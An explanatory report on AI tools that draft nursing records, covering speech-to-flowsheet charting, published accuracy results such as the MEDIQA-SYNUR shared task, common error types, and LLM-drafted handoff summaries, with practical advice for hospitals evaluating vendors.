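# AI and Nursing Records: Which Documentation Tasks Can Be Automated, and Whether They Go First

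## What nurses record and what AI tools do with it

Nursing documentation is the record nurses keep of their patients' condition and the care they give. In American hospitals, almost all of it goes into an electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores and displays patient records. A 2009 law, the HITECH Act, gave hospitals money to adopt EHRs, and nearly all of them did. Several companies now sell tools that draft parts of the nursing record. These tools combine speech recognition with large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can read, sort and write it. Physicians had such tools first. Microsoft already sold one to physicians when it introduced a version for nurses in December 2025.

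A hospital nurse makes several kinds of records in a shift, for different readers. How much of this work an AI tool can take over depends on the kind of record.

### The records of one shift

Nurses make most of their entries in flowsheets, which are tables in the EHR with a fixed row for each observation, such as pulse, pain score or urine output, and a column for each time. Their main purpose is to help the next nurse or physician quickly see whether a patient is getting better or worse. *Quantifying and Visualizing Nursing Flowsheet Documentation Burden in Acute and Critical Care* (Collins, Couture and colleagues, 2018) found that nurses on acute wards made on average 631 to 875 flowsheet entries by hand in a 12-hour shift, or about one a minute. Monitors and other connected devices supplied 5–20% of all entries.

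Nurses write narrative notes about events that do not fit a table, such as when a patient falls or suddenly gets worse. In a few sentences, the nurse describes what happened, what they did and whom they called. Other clinicians read the note that day, and lawyers may read it years later.

The medication administration record (MAR) lists each dose given, withheld or refused, with the time and a signature. Nurses check it to avoid giving the same dose twice, and it serves as evidence if anyone later disputes what the patient received. Where nurses scan barcodes before giving a drug, the scan already fills in part of the entry.

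A care plan sets out the patient's problems, the goals and what the nurses intend to do about them. Medicare requires hospitals to have one for every patient, but nurses seem to spend very little time on them. *Exploring nurses' multitasking in clinical settings using a multimethod study* (2023) reports 0.6 minutes of work on care plans in a day of nursing, compared with 170 minutes on handoffs. A handoff is the transfer of a patient from one nurse to the next, in which the outgoing nurse passes on what they know, partly in speech and partly in writing.

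Finally, insurers, accreditation bodies and government agencies receive reports that draw on some of what nurses chart. In nursing homes and home care, nurses also complete long assessments that the federal government requires.

Payment and law shape the everyday entries too. Visker (2026), who works for Aiva Health, a seller of voice charting, writes in *What 2 Million Flowsheet Rows Tell Us About Ambient Documentation for Nurses* that for some patients the hospital's payment depends on the time an intravenous infusion stops. Nurses also chart defensively because of a common hospital maxim that undocumented care did not happen. Jacques, Will and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Nurses’ Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* that nurses in focus groups at NYU Langone Health, a system with four teaching hospitals, said they did some charting to cover themselves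 and that it had no clinical use. A blank cell is poor evidence that care did not happen, because the nurse may have spent the next hour helping a patient in cardiac arrest in the next room instead of charting.

A hospital should ask whether it needs an entry before it asks whether AI can draft it, because deleting an unneeded entry saves all of the work, while drafting it with AI saves only part and leaves the nurse something to check. The NYU nurses complained about an oral health assessment required for every patient, and the hospitals then limited it to patients on ventilators or with a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe. UCHealth, another American health system, reviewed its flowsheets more broadly. EHRIntelligence reported that UCHealth kept an item only if it met at least one of several criteria, including that patient care needs it, that the nurse is the best or only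 person to record it, or that a rule requires it.

### Six steps from the bedside to the report

The same six steps produce each of these records. A pain score is a good example of them because it looks like the simplest entry.

1. **Observe.** The nurse asks the patient to rate the pain from 0 to 10, and watches how the patient moves and breathes while answering.
2. **Capture.** The nurse puts the answer into a lasting form: a keystroke, a scrap of paper or a spoken sentence that a phone records.
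3. **Code into fields.** A person or a program turns the words into permitted values in the right rows.
4. **Judge.** The nurse decides whether the score is believable and what it calls for, such as a warm compress, a drug or a call to the physician.
5. **Sign.** The nurse attests that the entry is true. An attestation is a named person's statement, by signature, to that effect.
6. **Send.** The entry goes to whoever uses it next: a colleague, the billing office, a government agency.

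The order is that of the record. At the bedside a nurse often judges first and writes much later.

Software is strongest at capture and coding. Visker describes a nurse saying in one breath that a patient has pain of 3 out of 10 in the upper right abdomen, that it aches, that the nurse applied a warm compress, and that the patient ate half of lunch and passed 150 cc of urine. Charting this by hand, the nurse would look for a separate place for each of at least six values. Some facts also need to go into several places. Eight of the 20 nurses in the NYU focus groups described charting the same finding more than once, such as a patient's skin condition or position in bed. Sending mostly means moving data that is already in fields, and ordinary software can do much of it without AI.

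Some observations require a person in the room. A monitor can supply a pulse, but no sensor measures pain. A tablet could collect a pain score from an alert patient, but it would probably miss that a patient who answers "3" is lying rigid and breathing shallowly. The person who sees this is also best placed to judge whether the 3 is right. Software can help by flagging a score that clashes with the last one. A person must still sign the entry, because signing it means taking responsibility for it.

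Coding and judging overlap more than the list suggests. Coding is transcription when the nurse says "three out of ten", but if the nurse says that the patient is "pretty sore but managing", somebody has to choose the number. If the tool chooses it, the tool has made a clinical judgment, and the nurse may not notice. *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on nurses' dictations and identified two kinds of error, one of which was in matching a described situation to a value on a medical scale.

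### Dictation, ambient documentation, and draft and sign

Documentation tools capture speech in two ways. In dictation, the nurse speaks to the device to make a record, as in Visker's example. In ambient documentation, software captures what people say during care and drafts the record from it. The same product may do both. *Introducing the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses* (Novick, 2025) describes Microsoft's tool as taking either a conversation with the patient or the nurse's spoken thoughts outside the room.

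A nurse who dictates has already chosen what to record, whereas an ambient tool has to pick it out of small talk, questions and interruptions, and misses anything the nurse sees but does not say. Nurses therefore need to say what they observe, or "care out loud", as Microsoft puts it. It is easy to say "your dressing is dry and the skin around it looks healthy", but a nurse may be more reluctant to say in front of the family that a patient seems confused or frightened, and would have to add that entry afterwards.

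Both methods normally end in draft and sign, in which AI drafts an entry and a clinician reviews and signs it before it enters the record. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses quick start guide* describes the steps for one product. The nurse obtains the patient's consent, opens the patient's chart on a phone and records for up to two hours. When the nurse presses stop, the software places values in flowsheet rows and marks them as unvalidated. The nurse can open the part of the transcript that each value came from, and then corrects any errors and files the result. The link between each value and the transcript disappears after filing. The product can also write a narrative note from a single recording, which the nurse edits and copies into the EHR. The note does not draw on the flowsheets or earlier recordings.

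Novick writes that only values the nurse has reviewed and accepted enter the record. The software records that the nurse accepted a value, but not whether she or he read it carefully first. The safety of draft and sign depends on that reading.

### Why nursing needs more than a physician's tool

Most experience with these tools comes from AI scribes, ambient products that record conversations and draft narrative clinical notes, mainly for physicians. A physician's visit suits them because it has a beginning and an end, two people talk through most of what matters, and the note is written in prose. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (2026) describes a scribe in a Stanford emergency department that turned one recorded conversation into four blocks of text within minutes: the history of the illness, the physical examination, the results, and the assessment and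 plan. Another block contained the physician's attestation that they had told the patient about the tool and reviewed the text.

Nurses return to the same patients all day and chart throughout, while a physician's encounter lasts 20 to 30 minutes, according to *Why Nursing Needs Its Own Approach to Ambient AI* (2026), an account by the vendor Commure. EHR data support this description. In *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover*, Xia, Lew and colleagues (2026) found that nurses on medical and surgical wards opened a median of six patients' charts per shift and switched from one patient's chart to another 61 times. Any recording tool therefore has to attach each remark to the right patient and the right hour, dozens of times a day.

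The form of the record is the other obstacle. Corbeil and colleagues describe hospital flowsheets with hundreds to thousands of rows. Each row accepts only a certain type of value, often a choice from a fixed list, and each hospital has its own set of rows. A reader can work out what a clumsy sentence in a physician's note means, but a value entered in the wrong row becomes a false observation that looks as trustworthy as the true ones around it. Microsoft also concedes that if a tool fills only some flowsheets, nurses have to fill the gaps afterwards.

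### How much of a shift goes to records

Published estimates of the share of nurses' time spent on documentation range from about a tenth to "up to 41%", a figure from an undated graphic by HHS, the US health department. Some of the variation reflects real differences between wards and countries, but much of it comes from how people measure the time and what they count as documentation.

EHR logs are now the most common source. The system time-stamps every action, and researchers add up the intervals between actions, leaving out long gaps as idle time. Xia and colleagues did this for 432 nurses and 6,812 shifts at a large St. Louis hospital in 2022, with a cut-off of five minutes. EHR use took a median of 260 minutes, or 34% of the shift. That total covers every use of the system. About 70% of the logged actions were looking up information, 9% concerned medications and only 6% were documentation,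 though shares of actions need not match shares of time. Six percent of roughly 2,100 actions is about 125 per shift, far fewer than the 631 or more entries that Collins and colleagues counted elsewhere, so one logged action probably often files several values at once. The total can be lower in intensive care. *Time Spent by Intensive Care Unit Nurses on the Electronic Health Record*, which covers 317 nurses at one institution in 2019 and 2020, reports about 17.5% of the shift.

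Log-based estimates of computer time depend on how long a user can go without clicking before being counted as idle. Moy, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of clinical documentation burden among physicians and nurses*, reviewed 35 studies and found cut-offs from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. With a long cut-off, time at the bedside between two clicks can count as computer time. Only about half of the studies that used logs explained how they separated active from idle time.

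The best-known recent figure comes from the NYU study, in which Jacques and colleagues report that "the time spent in flowsheets averaged 31.11% per 12-hour shift". They used the EHR vendor's February 2023 activity data for inpatient nurses across the system. Commure and others repeat the figure as a share of the shift, which would mean 3 hours and 44 minutes in flowsheets alone. The wording could also mean that flowsheets made up 31% of the time nurses spent in the EHR, which would be about 80 minutes if NYU nurses used the EHR as much as those in St. Louis.

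The second reading is more likely. Under the first, flowsheets alone would take nearly as much time as the St. Louis nurses spent on the entire EHR, including medications, messages and chart review. UCHealth also reported that all EHR work took a little over 30% of the shift. *Clinician and Health Care Leaders' Experiences with—and Perceptions of—COVID-19 Documentation Reduction Policies* (2021) cites earlier research in which documentation takes between a quarter and somewhat over a third of nurses' EHR time, and 31% falls within that range. These comparisons don't settle what happened at NYU, but they make 31% of the shift too doubtful a figure to support a business case.

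Observational studies give a different view because they also capture work done away from the screen. In *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues (2026) had observers follow nurses through 177 day shifts in five Italian hospitals. Documentation, record review and data entry together took about 9% of the recorded time, and spoken handoffs took another 4%. The multitasking study puts documentation at 21%, and an older American study of 767 nurses, cited by Ivziku and colleagues, found 35%. These figures differ partly because the studies define documentation differently. A Welsh study discussed in *Recognising and responding to clinical deterioration in acute hospitals* (2026) found 10.6%, but its observers had put some record work under headings such as "handover" and "admin and clerical". By contrast, in *Time Savings Through an AI Speech Assistant for Nursing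 Documentation*, a study of German nursing homes, Schwabe, Ferizaj and colleagues (2026) counted even the walk to the ward office and the wait for a free computer. Observation is also expensive, so the samples are small, and people may work differently when watched.

Self-report is the cheapest method and the least precise. In the NYU focus groups, nurses' guesses of how much of their shift they spent on documentation ranged from 10% to 50%.

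Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, conclude from this variety that no universal percentage is defensible. They are right, but a hospital still needs a working figure. There is reasonably good evidence that nurses on general wards in the United States spend about a third of their shift in the EHR for all purposes. Making entries most likely takes between one and two and a half hours of a 12-hour shift, though the older American study's figure is well above that range. A tool that drafts entries can shorten only this time, not the larger part of screen time that nurses spend reading.

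## Charting: turning a nurse's speech into flowsheet entries

When a nurse says "voided 150, pain's a three", software that charts from speech has to supply the flowsheet row, unit and list option for each fact, because she doesn't name them. Corbeil and colleagues at Microsoft describe a system that does this in three steps.

### From a sentence to a row

The Microsoft team started from three hospitals' flowsheet layouts, which list the rows and their permitted values but hold no patient data. Suppose a nurse at one of these hospitals says, "Lungs are clear, he's on two liters by nasal cannula, and he walked to the bathroom with one person helping."

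An LLM first splits the transcript into consecutive pieces, each about one clinical topic. The example sentence would become three pieces, one each about the lungs, the oxygen and the walk.

For each piece, the software then shortlists the rows closest to it in meaning. To find them, it turns the piece and every row into vectors, long lists of numbers that are similar when two texts have similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors *a* and *b* is their cosine similarity, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. "Walked to the bathroom with one person helping" shares no words with a row named "Mobility: assistance level", but its vector should be close to that row's.

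In the last step, an LLM receives the piece and the shortlist and fills in the rows that the nurse's words support, in the format each row allows. For example, it must convert "one person helping" to the exact option the hospital uses, perhaps "assist x1".

The system uses a shortlist because a full flowsheet layout has hundreds or thousands of rows, which was more than most LLMs could take in at once when the team built it. Models also tend to overlook material in the middle of a very long input. But if the shortlist leaves out a row that the nurse's speech should fill, that row stays empty however good the last step is, and the record lacks a fact the nurse stated.

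The team also kept a set of earlier dictations and their correct entries for each hospital. For each new dictation, the software gave the LLM the most useful examples. This helps with local habits of speech, such as an abbreviation that only one hospital uses.

### How often the entries are right

The researchers tested the system on 149 dictations that nurses at the three hospitals made on their rounds. Expert nurses had marked 1,788 observations in these dictations, an average of 12 per dictation. The researchers scored each model with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the facts in the dictation that the model captured correctly). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here on a scale of 0 to 100. The table gives the results for three of the four OpenAI models they tested.

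| Model | Hospital dictations, no examples | Hospital dictations, with examples | Synthetic dictations, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.5 | 92.4 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 90.6 | 88.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.5 | 89.1 | 75.6 |

Local examples raised the two larger models' scores by about four points and the small model's by almost eight. The small model with examples scored higher than either larger model without them. Setting up the tool with a hospital's own flowsheet rows and its own nurses' dictations may therefore matter more than the choice of model, so a hospital comparing products should ask whether the vendor will do this.

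If a score of 92.4 means that precision and recall are both 0.924, the tool makes 12 entries for a dictation containing 12 facts, and about 11 are right. That leaves one wrong entry and one missed fact, which can be the same mistake, since entering a 4 in place of a 3 counts as both. If errors were independent across facts, the tool would get all 12 right in 0.924¹² of dictations, or about 39%. In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult dictations, which would make the error-free share higher.

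At the error rates in the Microsoft test, a nurse who dictated all of the 631 to 875 entries that acute-care nurses were making by hand each shift in 2018 would have roughly 50 to 65 wrong entries to find, and about as many missing ones. A nurse who signed without reading them would file errors every day. Nurses also make mistakes when they type, and the test did not compare dictation with typing.

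Some of these errors may be in the reference labels. Two of the team's expert annotators labelled the same random tenth of the synthetic dictations and agreed on 86.8% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.634. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement, and that the annotators achieved a little under two thirds of the possible improvement over chance. If two experienced nurses chart the same words differently, no tool can match both of them. The agreement figure comes from synthetic dictations and the 92.4 from real ones, so the two can't be directly compared, but the same group of annotators labelled both sets.

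Most of the remaining mistakes were of two kinds. Some came from choosing a value on a clinical scale, as when a nurse says that a patient "squeezes my hand, but weakly" and the row requires a muscle strength score from 0 to 5. Others came from inferring an identifier that the nurse had left out, as if she said "the drain put out 40" about a patient with two drains. In both cases the nurse's words do not contain the answer. A better model might guess more accurately, or check the chart to see how many drains there are, but it is easier for the nurse to say "left chest drain" and "four out of five".

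### Newer models and a harder test

Real dictations contain patient information, so hospitals rarely share them. The Microsoft team therefore published SYNUR, a set of 223 synthetic dictations with 3,000 labelled observations. They began with 80 invented dictations that practicing nurses had checked for realism. GPT-4o extracted the clinical concepts from these and proposed others, and an experienced nurse corrected the resulting list of 193. GPT-4o then generated fictional patients and dictations about them, with hesitations and mid-sentence corrections, and expert nurses labelled the observations. The synthetic dictations average 185 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with averages of 28 to 88 for real dictations at the three hospitals. GPT-5, used as a judge, also rated them somewhat less realistic than the real ones. GPT-4o did best on this set, perhaps because it had generated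 the text.

Microsoft researchers organized a 2026 competition, MEDIQA-SYNUR, based on SYNUR. Every team received the same simulated dictations, labeled by expert nurses, and had a few days in February to submit results. *Overview of the MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026 Shared Task* (Michalopoulos, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 teams participated and describes the competition as the first of its kind.

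The scores look worse than earlier ones. *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026) reports an F1 of 80.4 with GPT-5.2, a newer model than any in the Microsoft paper. *Team MKC at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Hwang and Kwak, 2026) reports 79.6 with GPT-5.1. A University of Pennsylvania team ranked first, so it presumably scored higher than both.

Problems with the test explain much of the drop. Karim and Uzuner sorted their system's errors on the 199 test dictations: 608 entries that did not match the answer key and 485 facts in the key that the system had not matched. About 150 errors on each side arose because the key had some row numbers with a leading zero ("03") and the system's output did not. If all those entries were otherwise correct, ignoring the zeros would raise the score to about 86. Exact matching also counted harmless differences in wording as errors. The key described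 a patient's pain in free text 12 times, and the system never matched the wording exactly. Hwang and Kwak also found temperatures of 37.5°C that appeared as "375" in the data.

Even setting aside the row-number problem, the system made about two wrong or superfluous entries per dictation and missed nearly two facts. Of its unmatched entries, 82% were in rows that the nurses who wrote the key had left empty for that patient. Some were reasonable readings of what the nurse said. For instance, the system filled in "secondary diagnosis" dozens of times, while the key used that row only three times in all. The winning Pennsylvania system had the same problem. In *Route, Extract, and Verify*, a talk about that system, Sy Hwang says that selecting too many rows was the main source of error during its development. In response, the team narrowed the candidate rows, sent each part of the work to a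 specialized model, and compared the outputs of several models, with a further check where they disagreed.

Unneeded entries in a draft make extra work for the nurse even when they are accurate, because she has to read and delete them. Any she leaves in make the flowsheet harder for the next nurse to scan. A hospital can limit the problem by switching off rows that its nurses rarely use.

Teams in the competition also tested whether the shortlist is still necessary. When Hwang and Kwak gave their model the ten most likely rows for each piece of a dictation, along with similar past examples, recall on the development data rose from 69% to 85%. Karim and Uzuner found that the shortlist's value depends on the model. With examples in the prompt, a smaller model, Llama 4 Scout, did slightly better with a shortlist (73.2 against 72.5), while GPT-5.2 did better with all 193 rows (80.3 against 77.4).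 Given a shortlist and no examples, GPT-5.2 found more of the facts but made many more unsupported entries, as if completing a checklist. A hospital flowsheet can be ten times as long as SYNUR's list, so these results don't settle whether a hospital can drop the shortlist, but vendors with a recent model should try working without one.

Karim and Uzuner had GPT-5.2 audit its own entries against the transcript, remove what lacked support and add what was missing. This raised the score only from 80.27 to 80.36, so a second pass by the same model does not replace the nurse's own check.

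These models are all old by late-2026 standards, and current ones would probably score higher. It is hard to tell from the competition how much higher, because part of the shortfall comes from the answer key. Hwang and Kwak found no gain when they moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

### Noise, accents and mixed languages

The synthetic dictations were created as text, so they contain no speech recognition errors. On a ward, speech recognition comes first, and its errors carry into the later steps. For example, it can confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", and both may be plausible urine volumes.

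Further training can make speech recognition much more accurate for nurses' speech. In *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, at a hospital in Taiwan where nurses speak Mandarin mixed with English terms, drug names and local abbreviations. On 327 recordings from routine care, it got 44.8% of the characters and words wrong. The error rate fell to 6.7% after the team trained it further on about 24 hours of recordings from 525 of the hospital's nurses, plus a smaller amount of ward conversation and computer-generated speech full of drug names and clinical terms.

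Retraining the speech recognition also improved the notes. GPT-4o sorted each transcript into a short note with four fields: data, action, response and teaching. The notes scored an F1 of 0.70 with the original speech recognition, 0.82 with the retrained version, and 0.85 with transcripts typed by people. This test is easier than the ones above because it measures only whether the right fields contain something. The team also checked the content for hallucinations, which are statements in a draft that nothing in the source supports, and reported a rate of 2.5%. GPT-4o judged its own notes, so the true rate could be higher.

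Nurses at the hospital could choose whether to use the system, and the number of notes they made with it doubled to 65,417 a month during 2025. That is better evidence of usefulness than most surveys, but it doesn't measure how carefully the nurses read the drafts.

An average error rate can also hide the fact that a tool hardly works for some nurses. American wards employ many nurses who trained abroad, and a tool that makes more errors with one accent gives nurses who have it more to correct than their colleagues. Trials should therefore report errors by speaker. They should also take place on the ward, with alarms sounding and a television on. Nurses can also adapt to the tool. Su and colleagues cite an earlier Taiwanese study in which recognition accuracy for 21 nurses rose from 87% to 95% over four sessions, as they learned to speak at a steadier pace and volume.

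### Monitor, dictation or ambient listening

Speech is the wrong way to enter readings that a device has already recorded. A bedside monitor can send pulse, blood pressure and oxygen saturation straight to the EHR, where the nurse confirms the readings that belong in the flowsheet. Ventilators and infusion pumps can send their settings and volumes the same way, as can the portable devices nurses use to take vital signs on general wards. This transfer involves no language model that could mistranscribe a number or put it in a neighboring row. Connected devices supplied only 5–20% of flowsheet entries in the 2018 count. A hospital whose nurses still copy readings from a device's screen into the EHR should connect the devices before it buys a speech tool.

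Direct feeds can also enter wrong values. An oxygen probe that slips off a finger can report a saturation of 82% in a patient whose oxygen level is normal, and a monitor that staff have not reassigned after a discharge will send one patient's pulse to another's chart. Someone has to look at the patient before accepting an odd value.

For flowsheet entries that no device can supply, nurses can use either dictation or ambient documentation, but most of the evidence is about dictation. The MEDIQA-SYNUR organizers say they aim to capture information from nurse-patient conversations, but their test material is dictation, so a vendor that quotes these scores for an ambient product is quoting results from an easier task.

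Koeszegi (2026) describes an Austrian project's prototype for nursing homes, which drafts documentation from recorded conversations between care workers and residents. The 15-month project involved 24 care workers and 19 residents. After four staged interactions, the team recorded 40 episodes of real care. Every summary contained something useful for the record, but the summaries also included content that was inaccurate or did not belong there. Some of the errors were inferences that the conversation did not support.

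The real recordings also revealed problems, especially with privacy and autonomy, that earlier design work with the same groups had missed. The recorder created tensions between care workers and residents, which is understandable because someone washing or dressing a resident hears about family quarrels, money and fear of dying, and the recording takes place in the resident's home. With ambient listening, the resident has to trust both the software that selects what goes into the draft and the person who edits it.

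Dictation is therefore the better default for flowsheets. Ambient listening makes most sense when the nurse is recording the patient's own answers, as in an admission interview about allergies, previous falls and who is at home to help. The nurse would otherwise type while the patient talks, and both know the conversation is for the chart.

### Which rows to start with

Visker, whose company sells a voice tool, reports that nurses who chart by voice use it most for the flowsheet rows on intake and output (what a patient drinks, receives by drip and passes), hourly safety rounds, and lines, drains and airways. They also often dictate comments that add context to a value.

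Intake and output, safety rounds, and lines and drains are sensible places to begin. Intake and output are numbers with a unit, and nurses record them many times a day, often with a cup or a urine bottle in hand and no computer nearby. Safety rounds have a few fixed items. When a nurse is working with lines and drains, her hands are busy and probably gloved. In all three, a wrong entry is fairly easy to spot if she checks it at once. She may not say which drain she means, so the tool should ask when the patient has more than one.

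Rows that require a judgment, such as scales for sedation, confusion or the risk of pressure injuries, should come later. The nurse should state the score, and the tool should leave the row empty if she doesn't. A description such as "a bit muddled this morning" can go into a comment.

Visker's data show what nurses like to say aloud, but they do not include an error rate. The total of two million rows is also small for several health systems, since nurses making manual entries at the 2018 rate would produce that many in about 2,300 to 3,200 shifts.

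Aiva's early customers began with a few flowsheet rows, and Visker writes that use and efficiency grew as they added more. A short list is easier to test, but the nurse has to remember which rows the tool covers and fill in the others by hand. The best compromise is to switch on whole tasks, such as all of intake and output, so that the nurse doesn't need the keyboard for them. A tool that handles urine but not vomit saves her very little.

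Different staff also need different ways to dictate. According to Visker, nursing assistants do well with a button they press to record one quick observation, even while carrying a tray. Physical and speech therapists prefer to start a recording, talk at length and let the software sort what they said into flowsheet rows.

### Errors that accuracy tests miss

F1 measures how well the entries match what the nurse said, so it cannot detect cases where the nurse's account differs from what happened. These cases include several of the most serious charting errors.

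The tool cannot chart care that the nurse gives in silence and does not mention afterwards, such as turning a patient or checking the heels for redness. These omissions are harder for her to notice than a wrong value, because the entries she reviews all look right and the missing one is a blank among hundreds of other blanks. The tool could help by displaying the rows that are due and still empty, as long as it does not fill them in.

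Much of what nurses chart is normal, so it is tempting to fill in findings they did not state individually. Hospitals commonly let nurses record a body system as "within defined limits", which means that every finding on a standard list is normal. One sample dictation in the Microsoft paper describes a tender abdomen and then adds, "All other body systems within defined limits." Depending on the flowsheet's layout, software could turn that sentence into one general entry or into separate normal findings for the heart, lungs, skin, nerves and so on, each of which looks like the result of a separate examination. With separate entries, a nurse who listened to the lungs but never looked at the skin would be signing for normal findings on both.

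Nurses could already click through normal findings before AI. Speech makes this shortcut faster, and an LLM may add to the danger by entering a normal value that nobody stated, because normal is the most likely answer. A hospital should require that its vendor's tool never enter "normal" unless the nurse's words support it, and that it record a general phrase as a general entry unless the nurse names the body systems she examined.

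Charting on the wrong patient is a rarer but more serious error. If the nurse dictates with the previous patient's chart open, every value will be entered for the wrong person, even if the transcription is perfect. The nurse may not catch this on review, since a pain score of 3 or 150 cc of urine would be plausible for almost anyone on the ward. Microsoft's tool relies on the nurse to open the right chart first. In Visker's example, the nurse names the room aloud, which fails if two patients share a room or one of them moves. Scanning the patient's wristband before recording is safer, and nurses already do this before giving drugs. The patient's name should also stay on the screen while the nurse checks the draft.

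The recorded time can be wrong in the same way, because nurses often speak well after the event. If a nurse empties a drain at 10:50 but reports it at 11:40, a tool that uses the recording time puts the output in the wrong hour. This can matter when urine output is falling after surgery or when an infusion's stop time determines payment, though it hardly matters for a meal. Nurses need to get into the habit of saying the time, and the draft should show it next to each value.

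### What hospitals can buy in late 2026

Microsoft, which developed the published pipeline, also sells the nursing version of Dragon Copilot. The pipeline's scores come from a research system with 2025 models, so the product may not perform as well with a hospital's own flowsheets. Aiva Health sells a voice assistant for registered nurses, nursing assistants and therapists.

Fourteen German nursing homes have put a mobile speech assistant into routine use. Schwabe and colleagues found that documentation time there fell from about 54 to 39 minutes, while time spent reviewing entries rose slightly. China Medical University Hospital in Taiwan built its own system and keeps the code private. Few hospitals have the staff to build their own, but any hospital can copy the step that helped most there, which was collecting recordings of its own nurses. Before signing a contract, a hospital can ask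 the vendor to test the product on such recordings, using the hospital's own flowsheet rows, and to count wrong entries, extra entries and omissions separately.

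## Handoffs, patient summaries and care plans

A tool that drafts a handoff, a patient summary or a care plan note works from what is already in the record, whereas a tool that charts from speech turns a nurse's words into new entries. The drafting tool has to select what the reader needs and condense it, and it can repeat any mistake the record contains. If someone once entered a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have, a faithful summary will include it, and the next nurse is more likely to see it there than in the old entry.

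Charting tools save nurses time only on making entries, but a summary could also save them time reading the record. Epic's *Nurses save time and keep families connected using AI* describes a start-of-shift summary at Riverside Health in Virginia. Nurses who used it spent 10% to 20% less time reviewing notes and results than colleagues who didn't. Epic sells the tool, and nurses who choose to use it may already be quicker readers.

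### How software drafts a shift summary

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, describe a system that three Taipei hospitals introduced in October 2024. When a nurse selects a patient, the hospital's software collects data from nine record systems. It sends the data for each section of the handoff to an LLM, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with instructions written for that section. The software then assembles the drafts into one document for the nurse to edit and confirm. These are some of the sections:

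| Section | Period covered | The LLM's task |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 8 hours | List the readings in order |
| Laboratory results | 48 hours | Mark values that are too high or too low |
| Cultures | 6 days | Give the specimen, result and status |
| Radiology reports | 24 hours | Summarize the important abnormalities |
| Surgery | 48 hours | Give the procedure, times, blood loss and anesthesia |
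| Recommendations | Not specified | Draft nursing priorities, monitoring and precautions |

The time limits determine much of what the handoff includes, and they are crude. A blood clot on a scan from two days ago drops out of the radiology section, although it still matters. Two days of kidney results can look stable when the values have been rising for a week. Hospitals should let findings like these stay in the handoff until a clinician removes them.

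Some of the work does not need an LLM. Ordinary software can compare a laboratory value with its normal range without misreading the number. The LLM is more useful for condensing prose, such as radiology reports and specialists' notes. Its riskiest task is writing the recommendations section. The Taipei team told the LLM not to make inferences, but any recommendation is an inference. The nurse who has spent the shift with the patient should write that section.

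Average time to complete a handoff document fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes per patient to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. The estimated saving is about two minutes per patient using the raw averages, but 63 seconds using the study's statistical model. A nurse with five to seven patients would save about 5 to 14 minutes a shift, depending on the estimate.

Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, again depending on the hospital, shift and month. Many of them were therefore reading the drafts, but it is unclear whether they were correcting drug doses or clumsy phrases. The study did not measure errors. Its figures for review time are also doubtful, because the LLM's drafting time is 15% of the nurses' review time for every hospital, shift and month. The researchers probably divided a total by a fixed ratio.

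### What a link to the source can show

Several tools link each statement in a draft to the record entry that supports it. HCA Healthcare, the largest American hospital company, developed one with Google that retrieves and cites relevant records and displays the EHR beside the draft. Nurses can add their own notes during the shift. According to Google's *Can AI save nurses millions of hours of paperwork?*, nurses at one pilot hospital rated the tool 86% factual and 90% helpful. Google does not explain what the 86% measures, but if it means that one statement in seven was wrong or unsupported, a nurse would find errors in most handoffs.

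Software can also check a draft before the nurse sees it. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a system that identifies passages with weak support in the source, rewrites only those and keeps a list of the changes for a reviewer.

Links speed up checking, but they only show where a statement came from, so even the false penicillin allergy would have a working link. Links also don't help a nurse notice what the summary leaves out.

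Errors can build up when one summary becomes a source for the next. Epic says its end-of-shift tool uses earlier notes, among other records, and some of those notes may also be AI drafts. Software should therefore take facts from the original record of a measurement, order or dose wherever it can, and use earlier summaries only for information recorded nowhere else.

Condensing can also remove doubt, so that "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a test of whether AI preserves diagnostic uncertainty, includes a handoff prompt that forbids this. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer*, a study of calls about patients with heart attacks, the LLM several times made the related error of reporting a drug as given when the physician had only considered it or had it ready. A nurse who believed such a summary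 might not give a dose the patient needed. Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order.

### What the receiving nurse still has to ask

Even a perfect summary of the record omits anything the outgoing nurse didn't write down. An observation such as "He seems off today" may be the most important part of a handoff, but flowsheets often have no row for it.

Conway, Hada and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, tested whether LLMs could extract information from handoff conversations. Two nurses labeled 203 simulated conversations. The best model, GPT-5.2, was fairly good at detecting whether the speakers had covered checklist items such as allergies, pain and infusions (F1 0.85). It did about as well at finding statements such as "I don't know his allergies" (0.84), although there were few of these. It scored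 only 0.41 on vague or uncertain statements in general. The two nurses also hardly agreed on which statements were uncertain (kappa 0.12), so the low score partly reflects how hard the task is even for people.

The researchers suggest that software could list topics it did not detect as "items to check" before the outgoing nurse leaves. They warn that wrongly marking a topic as covered is worse than wrongly listing it as missing, because the receiving nurse may not ask about a topic marked as covered.

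With or without such a list, she should ask four things:

- What worries you about this patient?
- What have you done or seen that you haven't charted yet?
- What has changed since the software wrote this draft?
- What still needs doing, by when, and who will do it? A phrase like "bloods to be checked later" leaves the job with nobody.

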